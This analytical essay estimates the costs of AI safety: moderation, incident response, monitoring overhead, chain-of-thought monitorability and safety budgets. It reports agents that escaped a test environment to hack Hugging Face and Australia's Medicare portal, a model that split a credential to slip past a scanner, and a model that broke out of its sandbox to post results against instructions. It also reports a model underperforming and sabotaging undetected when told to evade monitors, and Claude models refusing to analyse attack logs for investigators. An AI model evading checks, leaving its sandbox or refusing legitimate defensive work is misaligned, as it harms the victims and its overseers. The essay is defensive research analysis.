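*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function. At TikTok's latest ratio of moderators to users, a chatbot with that many users would need about 3,150 moderators. This estimate would be a poor guide to what OpenAI needs, because reviewing private conversations is different work from moderating public posts.

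A popular video may reach 100,000 people. Three minutes of a moderator's time can protect all of them, and any of them can report the video if the moderator misses it. A harmful answer in a private chat usually reaches one person, who may have asked for it and so have no reason to report it. Human review of each case therefore protects far fewer people, and software has to find more of the harmful answers. Human review also intrudes more on users' privacy, since a reviewer may have to read months of conversation to understand one message.

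In other ways a chatbot is easier to protect than a social platform. A platform receives a post after someone has made it, whereas an AI developer controls the model that writes the answer. The developer can train the model to refuse, or stop an answer partway through, without having to find and delete copies later. If refusals work well, reviewers may have fewer cases to handle than there are attempts at misuse.

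The DSA reports of AI developers reflect this poor fit. Anthropic's report covers only some features of Claude.ai, and Anthropic says the standard templates do not always suit such a service. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says OpenAI counts warnings under "suspension", and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. A rise in recorded suspensions could therefore mean OpenAI sent more warnings. Neither company's overview gives a number of moderators, so readers cannot make the comparison that is possible for TikTok.

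ChatGPT's search function has grown quickly enough to bring it under the DSA's strictest rules. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe* reports that its average monthly European users rose from 11.2 million in one six-month period to 41.3 million in the next, which ended in March 2025. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and that it is unclear whether the rules will ever cover the chat function itself. They compare it with Snapchat, which the European Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. A chatbot is probably more like the private messages.

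### The Hugging Face breach

In a serious incident in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test environment broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.

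No OpenAI customer started this attack. The risk of such an incident depends more on how many agents a developer runs and what they can do than on how many people use its products. But a serious failure by a public model could require a similar response, since the developer would have to search its records, close the weakness and tell the people affected.

By early August, OpenAI had spent three million hours of graphics processor time on its investigation. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), three outside experts valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the type of chip, with about $7 million as a reasonable estimate. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, and other AI agents to search more than seven billion log entries. At $7 million, each entry cost about a tenth of a cent. If people earning $90 an hour had spent one minute on each entry, the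 search would have taken about 117 million hours and cost $10.5 billion.

AI agents therefore made an otherwise impossible search affordable. The full response still cost more than the estimate, which covers compute but leaves out staff, legal advice and repairs. However, Forlini notes that OpenAI may have taken the processors from its research budget instead of buying extra capacity, in which case it had to delay research rather than spend more on compute.

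Seven million dollars would pay for about eight days of human review at the hypothetical service with a billion exchanges a day. It would be 14 per cent of the $50.4 million that the hypothetical developer with a million exchanges a day spends on safety each year. A smaller developer would have fewer logs to search, but it would still need experts who could lead an investigation at short notice.

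Incidents also cost their victims money. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defences. The $100 million was a request, not an estimate of damage, but it was many times the likely cost of OpenAI's own investigation.

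### The Medicare breach

A second case shows how long an incident can stay hidden. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used government emails to reconstruct what followed.

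| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email during a daily check of a public inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness |

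OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. It told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information. But Australia's prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, so even a breach that apparently did little direct harm created a good deal of work for officials.

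Part of the delay came after OpenAI sent its warning. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for public tips, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. A phone call to a named contact would have cost OpenAI almost nothing and could have prevented much of this delay.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

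New laws in the European Union and California require developers to report some incidents to the authorities. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company's practices, including incident response, fit both sets of rules.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The July 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for a first report. Developers have two days after learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

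California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. If there is an immediate risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The act defines critical safety incidents fairly narrowly, to include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

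If the five-day deadline had applied and run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 17 August. The 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. It isn't clear that either rule covered this breach. Both require reports to regulators, so Services Australia would not necessarily have learned of the breach any sooner if OpenAI had met the deadline.

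Finding out what happened in an incident costs much more than writing the report. Developers also need enough investigators to reach a first conclusion within days, while others are still repairing the damage, which is harder than writing the report. The reporting deadlines start only when a developer learns of the incident or has good reason to suspect it. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents to report than one that rarely looks, so a low number of reports is not good evidence that a developer is safe.

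### What AI investigators can take over

AI agents can read logs, group related events, build a timeline and draft a notice. They are most useful when there is too much material for people to read. Running them continuously could shorten the time before a developer discovers a breach, which was the longest delay in the Medicare case. Delangue told Forlini that he did not understand why a leading AI company would not monitor its agents' logs all the time.

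Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes a new OpenAI system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model in training. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. Someone from each of the safety, security and research teams therefore has to be ready at any hour, and filling those three posts around the clock would take about 15 staff. False alarms can also waste compute if staff cannot explain them in time.

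Safeguards can hinder an investigation. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face first asked two of Anthropic's Claude models to analyse the logs of the attack. Both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run without those restrictions. Developers could reduce this problem by giving trusted investigators special access, but staff would also have to check who was asking and watch for abuse. A company that waits until it is under attack to arrange such access may lose hours or days.

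Investigators also need records they can trust. The secrets OpenAI's agents read included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to switch off a sensor or alter what it records. An AI agent that searched only the remaining logs could then conclude that nothing had happened. It would help to keep a separate copy of the logs that no agent can change, and to have people compare OpenAI's records with those of the companies it had attacked.

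Confirming an incident often depends on someone outside the company. OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI models were behind the attack, and meanwhile Hugging Face had to investigate an intruder it could not identify. In the Medicare case, Services Australia's own security staff and testers had to confirm what OpenAI had found, which took five days, including a weekend. Better AI tools at OpenAI could have helped them only by providing clearer evidence at the start.

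## Why more capable models cost more to monitor

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began monitoring its own agents more closely. The cost of this monitoring did not depend on how many people were using ChatGPT, so a developer's safety costs can rise as its models improve even if its traffic stays the same.

### New abilities need new rules and tests

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, in which Critical is the level above High. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July, High for cybersecurity. By September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated Astra Critical because it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's threat scenarios for Astra include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system that costs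 billions of dollars.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests for this reason. On a third, Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning setting tried, possibly in part because it remembered old vulnerabilities from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of that test from vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended.

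Some of this testing needs experts. In one exercise, experts supervised Astra while it attacked a browser and an operating system. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release, and up to 12 for the operating system. At $300 an hour, one expert watching the whole exercise would cost up to $15,900. A hundred such exercises would cost about as much as two days of human review at the hypothetical service with a billion exchanges a day.

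Responding to a test's results can cost far more than running the test. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It responded with isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and more monitoring, all before Astra had any public users.

### The damage from one miss

For a chat service, the expected harm from missed exchanges in a year is:

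expected harm = *N* × *b* × (1 − *r*) × *h*

If a new model makes the harm from one miss ten times as large, the developer has to cut the miss rate to a tenth, for example from 10 to 1 per cent, to keep the expected harm the same. A tenfold rise in use requires the same cut if the target is a constant number of misses. The best number of classifier updates a year rises with the square root of the harm per miss, so a tenfold increase in that harm would roughly triple it.

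Nobody has measured how much *h* rises from one model to the next, but tests of hacking ability give some idea. Irregular, an AI security company, gave Astra and Sol 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, and Irregular estimated that, across its tests, a success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. An attacker who got past Astra's safeguards could therefore do more for less money. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

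Developers can offset some of the added danger by making the model harder to misuse. In one test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27 per cent against Sol. Expected harm from such attacks would still be higher with Astra if each success did more than about three times as much damage as one against Sol.

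### Judging a long task as a whole

A chat classifier usually has a question and an answer to check, but an agent may work for hours or days, taking thousands of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the model's command because it contained a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the full credential was never visible to the scanner.

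In another case, OpenAI told the same model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit them to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up before finding the weakness, so it had caused no trouble.

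OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that examines the agent's *trajectory*, the full record of what it has done so far, and can stop the session. When the company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. OpenAI does not give a detection rate, and the test was too small to measure one precisely.

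As with long conversations, rereading the whole record at every check takes a lot of compute. A monitor that did this every 10,000 tokens during a million-token task would process 50.5 million tokens. A monitor that kept a short summary and read only the new part would process little more than a million, but the summary might leave out the first half of a split credential because it didn't look important at the time.

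Long tasks also raise costs even when the monitor doesn't reread anything. A request that once produced a 500-token answer may now start a task that produces 500,000 tokens. Even if monitoring overhead stays at the same percentage, monitoring that request costs a thousand times as much. A cost forecast based on the number of requests would miss this increase.

### When overhead rises and when it falls

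For a monitor that reads another model's work:

overhead = (monitor cost per token × tokens read) ÷ (model cost per token × tokens produced)

The model's cost per token here includes a share of the cost of processing its input. In the hypothetical case below, an agent produces 100,000 tokens and its tools return another 100,000 in the form of files, search results and other output. The monitor reads both. Each later row changes one thing about this case.

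| Case | Monitor cost per token | Tokens read | Model cost per token | Tokens produced | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 200,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 20% |
| Both models cost twice as much to run | 2 | 200,000 | 20 | 100,000 | 20% |
| Only the agent costs twice as much | 1 | 200,000 | 20 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Only the monitor costs twice as much | 2 | 200,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 40% |
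| The monitor reads everything three times | 1 | 600,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 60% |
| The agent needs a quarter of the tokens | 1 | 125,000 | 10 | 25,000 | 50% |

Monitoring overhead stays constant if the monitor's cost changes in proportion to the agent's and the amount the monitor reads stays in proportion to the amount the agent writes. It falls if an old monitor is still good enough to check a new, more expensive agent. It rises if the developer needs a stronger monitor for an agent that costs no more to run, or has to check the same work several times.

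In the last row, the agent has become more efficient, but the monitor still has to read 100,000 tokens of files and search results. Monitoring the task costs 38 per cent less than at the start, yet overhead more than doubles because the agent's own cost has fallen further. Real models improve in this way too. On a test of analysing software without its source code, Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the problems with about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol, which solved 68.7 per cent. A developer comparing two generations should therefore consider the monitoring cost per completed task as well as the overhead percentage.

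### What OpenAI's 20 per cent covers

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, an OpenAI announcement from 18 August 2026, gives an overhead figure for monitoring agents. OpenAI uses a cascade that starts with activation probes on every token the model generates. The probes pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more compute than the last. The investigators check the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

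OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts starts when the monitoring system flags a problem, so it does not limit how long misbehaviour can go unnoticed before then.

The company estimated the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, and said that it varied substantially between workloads. OpenAI required the monitoring for:

- all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol;
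- all other use of Astra with tools, a requirement added after the company decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical.

Astra had not yet been released, so the second requirement applied to use inside OpenAI. Neither requirement covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations, work without tools, or employees' everyday use of Sol, although OpenAI already had separate monitoring for internal coding agents.

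OpenAI's 20 per cent figure is relative to the compute it monitors, not its total compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. If the share were a tenth, monitoring would add 2 per cent to the total. In reinforcement learning, the figure also leaves out the compute used to update the model after each round of attempts. If generating the attempts took 60 per cent of a training run's compute, monitoring would add 12 per cent to the run's compute.

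If we ignore the compute used by the probes, the overhead is the share of work escalated multiplied by the compute needed to investigate it, relative to the compute needed to produce it. A 20 per cent overhead means that a fifth of the work is escalated if investigating it takes as much compute as producing it, or a twentieth if investigating takes four times as much. The August announcement gives neither the share escalated nor the relative compute. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed the stages after the probes as a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

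OpenAI's 20 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with the roughly 1 per cent that Anthropic estimated for its newest chat classifiers, because the two systems do different work. Anthropic's checks for people seeking help with one group of weapons, and usually has only a conversation to examine. OpenAI's checks for many kinds of misconduct by the model itself, in long records of tool use, and covers training runs in which the model is still learning how to behave. OpenAI also didn't publish the overhead for the same work with an earlier model, so its figure can't be used to work out how much of the overhead comes from greater capability.

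When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended similar monitoring to all public use of the model with tools. It said this came at a "significant compute cost" but gave no percentage. From then on, the cost depended on the number of users as well as the model's abilities.

### When a monitor cannot follow the work

A monitor can notice that an agent has used a stolen password even if the monitor could not carry out the attack itself. OpenAI's tests suggest that monitors can flag many severe kinds of misconduct from the agent's actions alone. Subtler misconduct is harder to recognise. If an agent does badly at safety research, the record of its actions may look the same whether it tried and failed or held back on purpose.

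Developers have relied on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, to tell such cases apart. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested many models as monitors of GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer. In a second comparison, extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. If the chain of thought becomes less informative, developers will get less detection for each additional dollar they spend on monitoring.

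Astra's chain of thought is already less informative than Sol's. It is less likely to contain incriminating information, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. Astra can also do far more without written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests suggesting that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and the company found no sign that it concealed reasoning inside unrelated text.

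The trend may be hard to avoid because some of the things that make models better also cause it. Pachocki (2026) reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which predict text more accurately also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on AI-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Pachocki calls both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but concludes that monitoring the chain of thought will get harder as models improve. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

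Weaker monitoring would increase the need for other safeguards. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. A developer that expects its monitors to miss more would need more thorough audits, and would probably have more incidents to investigate.

### The monitorability tax

A developer can regain some ability to monitor a model by using a smaller one and letting it reason for longer. OpenAI trained models of different sizes, the largest with about 100 times the pretraining compute of the smallest. It gave them all the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding, then tested them at different levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

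The likely explanation is that a larger model does more computation for each token, so it can work out more of a problem internally before writing anything, while a smaller model has to write down more of the steps. OpenAI calls the disadvantage of choosing the smaller model a *monitorability tax*. The developer must either use more inference compute to get about the same ability or accept slightly lower ability for the same compute.

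Suppose the larger model costs 10 units per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000 units. The smaller one costs 2 units per token but needs 8,000 tokens, or 16,000 units, so the tax is 60 per cent. The monitor also has eight times as much to read. At half a unit per token, monitoring adds 500 units for the larger model and 4,000 for the smaller, making the totals 10,500 and 20,000. Choosing the smaller model therefore nearly doubles the developer's bill and raises monitoring overhead from 5 to 25 per cent, but it gives the monitor a much better chance of understanding what the model did.

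The experiment doesn't show how large the tax would be in practice. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one did not fit the trend. The capability tests covered only maths, science and coding, and the comparison ignored the extra time users would have to wait. The models also predate Astra. In late 2025 OpenAI found that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability in two large training runs, but Astra's control over its chain of thought increased markedly during reinforcement learning.

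OpenAI also tried a cheaper way to give the monitor more reasoning to read. After a model answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and let the monitor read the new chain of thought. A developer would pay for this only in cases that needed a closer look. The follow-up improved detection, especially when the model had first reasoned only briefly, and the model revealed more in its reasoning than in its reply. OpenAI calls the results preliminary.

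### The case for cheaper monitoring

OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". If OpenAI is right, better models will also make better monitors, and safeguards can keep up. The same standard of monitoring should also cost less over time. Moving to a newer small model and better software cut the compute for Anthropic's chat classifiers threefold, before any change in their design.

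Probes may also make developers less dependent on written reasoning. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack, or earn a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes that detect this signal efficiently and in real time, and they could still work on a model that writes down very little. But reward hacking is only one kind of misconduct. Google's probes for cyberattacks missed more than 40 per cent of attacks that another AI had rewritten to avoid detection.

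A better-behaved model would also trigger fewer investigations. OpenAI had Astra and Sol complete the final step of the same 54,218 coding tasks, taken from its employees' work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Minor flags fell from 19.5 per cent of tasks with Sol to 13.6 per cent with Astra. Overall, Astra received about 30 per cent fewer flags. If the cost of investigations fell in proportion, an overhead of 20 per cent would become 14 per cent.

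This is the strongest evidence for the optimistic view, but the monitor judged both models by their chains of thought, and Astra's reveals less. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Astra also showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. This does not seem to explain the drop, because Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags in tasks where neither model showed such signs.

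Greater capability has clearly led OpenAI to monitor more so far, since it extended its coverage because of what Astra could do. It is much less certain whether each task will keep getting more expensive to monitor.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A useful test would keep the tasks and the standard of detection fixed. A developer could give two generations of models the same long tasks, with known misconduct in some of them, and measure how much compute the best monitor available for each generation needed to catch 95 per cent of the misconduct at a fixed rate of false alarms. If the compute per task rose from one generation to the next, monitoring would be getting harder faster than monitors were improving. Running the older monitor on both models as well would show how much harder the new model was to oversee.

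The misconduct would have to include deliberate attempts to evade the monitor, and good results might still not carry over to real use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an earlier OpenAI monitor for coding agents got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code. But OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in real, open-ended traffic.

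Outside evaluators could make such results more credible. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent experts work inside a developer to test specific claims. These include that monitors cover all internal uses of the developer's agents, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that they deserve trust. Trust is a concern because developers often build monitors from their own models, which may share the agent's faults.

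Researchers have already asked for part of this evidence. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 2025 position paper, co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, that urged developers to run standard tests of monitorability and publish the results with each model. Results from the same tests over several generations would show how quickly models were becoming harder to monitor. Developers would also need to publish detection rates alongside their monitoring costs, because they can reduce overhead by accepting more misses. OpenAI's August announcement gave no detection rate, so a later overhead figure of 10 or 40 per cent would not by itself show whether monitoring had become more efficient.

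## Safety budgets and competitive pressure

An overhead figure covers only the cost of one monitoring system. Developers publish little that shows their total safety spending or how much a rival could save by spending less, so outsiders have to combine a few disclosed figures with estimates.

### What developers disclose

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, about half of that with Microsoft, leaving an operating loss of $20.92 billion. These headline figures don't list safety spending separately, and it would be hard to isolate anyway because it includes compute, reviewers' wages, prizes for testers and part of the research payroll.

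On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI, but attach no sum of money to that duty. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, or about $1.85 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety, perhaps because the company wants to look like a normal business to investors.

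Figures on compute come closer to a safety budget. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* recommends that developers measure three things, including compute allocation, and gives a snapshot from inside the company. But a breakdown of compute doesn't include staff costs.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a standard format for reporting how a company divides its compute. The company would publish the figures every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Classifiers that look for misuse would have their own line. In an invented example, these classifiers take 4 per cent of all compute, serving customers takes 21 per cent, and most of the rest goes to making models more capable.

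That 4 per cent is equivalent to 19 per cent of the compute that serves customers, so the same spending can sound small or large depending on what a company divides it by. The percentages that developers have published, from Anthropic's 1 per cent to OpenAI's 20 per cent, also have different denominators, so nobody can add them up. Even Dean and Larsen's format would not show how much a company spends on reviewers and experts, or how much harm its classifiers miss.

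### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

Campaigners and regulators could ask developers to spend a fixed share of revenue on safety. Such a rule is easy to state, but the cost of safety does not rise and fall with revenue. The table applies a 12 per cent rule to the hypothetical service from earlier sections, with an assumed revenue of $10 per thousand exchanges. The service has fixed costs of $50 million a year and pays $1 to handle a thousand exchanges.

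| Exchanges a day | Yearly revenue | Budget at 12% | Cost of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $365 million | $44 million | $87 million |
| 1 billion | $3.65 billion | $438 million | $415 million |
| 10 billion | $36.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $3.7 billion |

The rule works for the middle service, gives the small one half of what it needs, and gives the large one about $700 million too much. It also fails if the price changes. If the middle service halved its prices and kept the same traffic, its safety budget would fall to $219 million while its costs stayed at $415 million.

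Setting the safety budget as a share of total compute has a similar problem. Dean and Larsen also consider a company that slows its research, so that serving customers takes 51 per cent of its compute instead of 21. If a rule held safety compute at 4 per cent of the total, it would fall from 19 to 8 per cent of the compute that serves customers. The company would screen each conversation less thoroughly because it had done less research.

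A spending percentage also doesn't show whether a company spends little on safety because it is efficient or because it is neglectful. When Anthropic replaced its old classifiers with a probe, its screening compute fell about 29-fold. Under a spending target, it would have had to spend the savings on other safety work. The easiest way to meet a target may be to relabel existing work, since training a model to follow instructions more closely can count as either safety or product development. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) expect companies to adjust or redescribe their work in this way. They would rather count some harmless projects as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else.

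The case for a fixed share is stronger in safety research, where nobody can tell in advance how much work is needed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, the developer loses little by committing before anyone knows how well the safety research will work, unless that research also makes models more capable. A developer could therefore promise a minimum share for safety research and still budget for its daily safety work according to need.

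### A budget in three parts

A developer could budget better by funding each part of the yearly cost formula according to what drives it. The cost of policies, gold sets, classifiers and red-teaming depends on the number of harms, languages and models, so the developer can fund them in advance. Screening and review should get a set amount per unit of traffic, so that their funding grows as soon as usage does. Incidents need a reserve, because nobody knows when they will happen.

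Suppose the hypothetical service expects two serious investigations a year at $7 million each, about what OpenAI's search after the Hugging Face breach probably cost in compute. It also expects a 5 per cent chance of an incident that costs $100 million. On average, incidents would then cost:

2 × $7 million + 0.05 × $100 million = $19 million

The service can subtract this from the $50 million that does not depend on traffic, which leaves $31 million for planned work.

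| Part of the budget | At 1 billion exchanges a day | At 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Planned work | $31 million | $31 million |
| Screening and review | $365 million | $730 million |
| Average cost of incidents | $19 million | $19 million or more |

A reserve equal to the average annual cost of investigations will be too small in some years. If investigations happen independently, a service that averages two a year will have more than four in about one year out of twenty. A $28 million reserve would cover the other nineteen years, but a $100 million incident would need insurance or an agreed line of credit. Without a reserve, the company is likely to pay for an investigation by cutting the budget for reviewers or the next round of tests, just when it has learned that its safeguards are weak.

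For AI agents, the part of the safety budget that scales with traffic should be based on tokens rather than requests, since one request may start a task that lasts for days. A new model also needs safety funding before it earns revenue. OpenAI had to monitor Astra and isolate its test environments before Astra had any customers, so a budget based on the previous quarter's traffic would have provided nothing for this work.

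Each part also needs a performance target. Otherwise a manager can stay within the budget by raising a classifier's threshold, which makes it miss more harm.

### The effect on profit

For compute, the effect on a developer's profit margin is simple to calculate:

points of margin lost = cost of serving the model as a percentage of revenue × overhead

If serving a model takes half of a company's revenue, a safety overhead of 20 per cent on serving costs reduces its profit margin by 10 percentage points, and an overhead of 1 per cent reduces it by half a point. OpenAI's safety reasoning, which had an overhead of 19 per cent in some launches, would reduce the margin by 9.5 points.

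Half of revenue is a reasonable round figure for the direct cost of AI services. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 per cent in the second quarter, which would put its direct costs at about 56 per cent of revenue. PitchBook based the estimate on compute data, before the public filing.

Half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be $8.4 billion. An extra 1 per cent on that would cost $84 million, less than a twentieth of the quarter's adjusted operating profit. An extra 20 per cent would cost $1.68 billion, or nine-tenths of that profit. These figures illustrate scale and are not a forecast, because Anthropic's accounts already include whatever it spends on safeguards. They do show that choosing an efficient cascade over a heavy monitor can determine whether a developer makes a profit.

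The same ten points of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would come to $1.3 billion, which would have increased its operating loss by only 6 per cent. Investors who accept a loss of $21 billion may accept one of $22 billion if they expect the company to dominate the market later. As long as investors accept such losses, a loss-making developer's willingness to pay for safety depends more on them than on its customers.

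These calculations exclude the cost of human reviewers. At 85 cents per thousand exchanges, reviewers cost the hypothetical service 8.5 per cent of its revenue, almost as much as a 20 per cent compute overhead would. A developer with very cheap classifiers may therefore still face strong pressure to cut reviewers.

### The race argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of why competitors might neglect safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

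A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. It would then get a payoff of about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*) × *s* if it let the leader win. Cutting safety pays whenever the first number is larger, which happens when *s* is greater than Δ / *e*. The safest course that lets the leader stay ahead is therefore:

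*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

In the model, when the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. If the lead shrinks to almost nothing, the leader's safety level does too. Armstrong and colleagues therefore conclude that teams can become more dangerous as they learn more about one another's progress. More teams and greater enmity can also raise the danger.

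Unlike a race with a single winner, the chatbot market lets several companies do well at once, and customers can change supplier every month. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) accepts that customers, courts and regulators normally give a company reasons to make its products safe, but argues that these reasons may be too weak for AI. In that case, each company could prefer a world where everyone is careful and still cut corners itself.

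They expect companies to cooperate more when they trust one another to do the same, gain more from shared caution, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, and suffer more if nobody is careful. Several of these conditions depend directly on how much safety slows a company down, and the model can be used to illustrate this. If better methods made each unit of safety slow a team by only a tenth as much, the team behind would have to give up ten times as much safety to catch up. A lead of 0.2 would then be enough for the leader to choose complete safety, even at an enmity of 1.

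### Replies to the argument

The argument that competition pushes developers to cut safeguards holds only if safeguards cost money or time. Screening is now cheap enough to weaken the argument about money. If serving takes half of revenue, a developer whose safeguards add 20 per cent to serving costs would have to charge 10 per cent more than a rival without them to earn the same profit per sale. If they add 1 per cent, the difference falls to 0.5 per cent, which few customers would notice.

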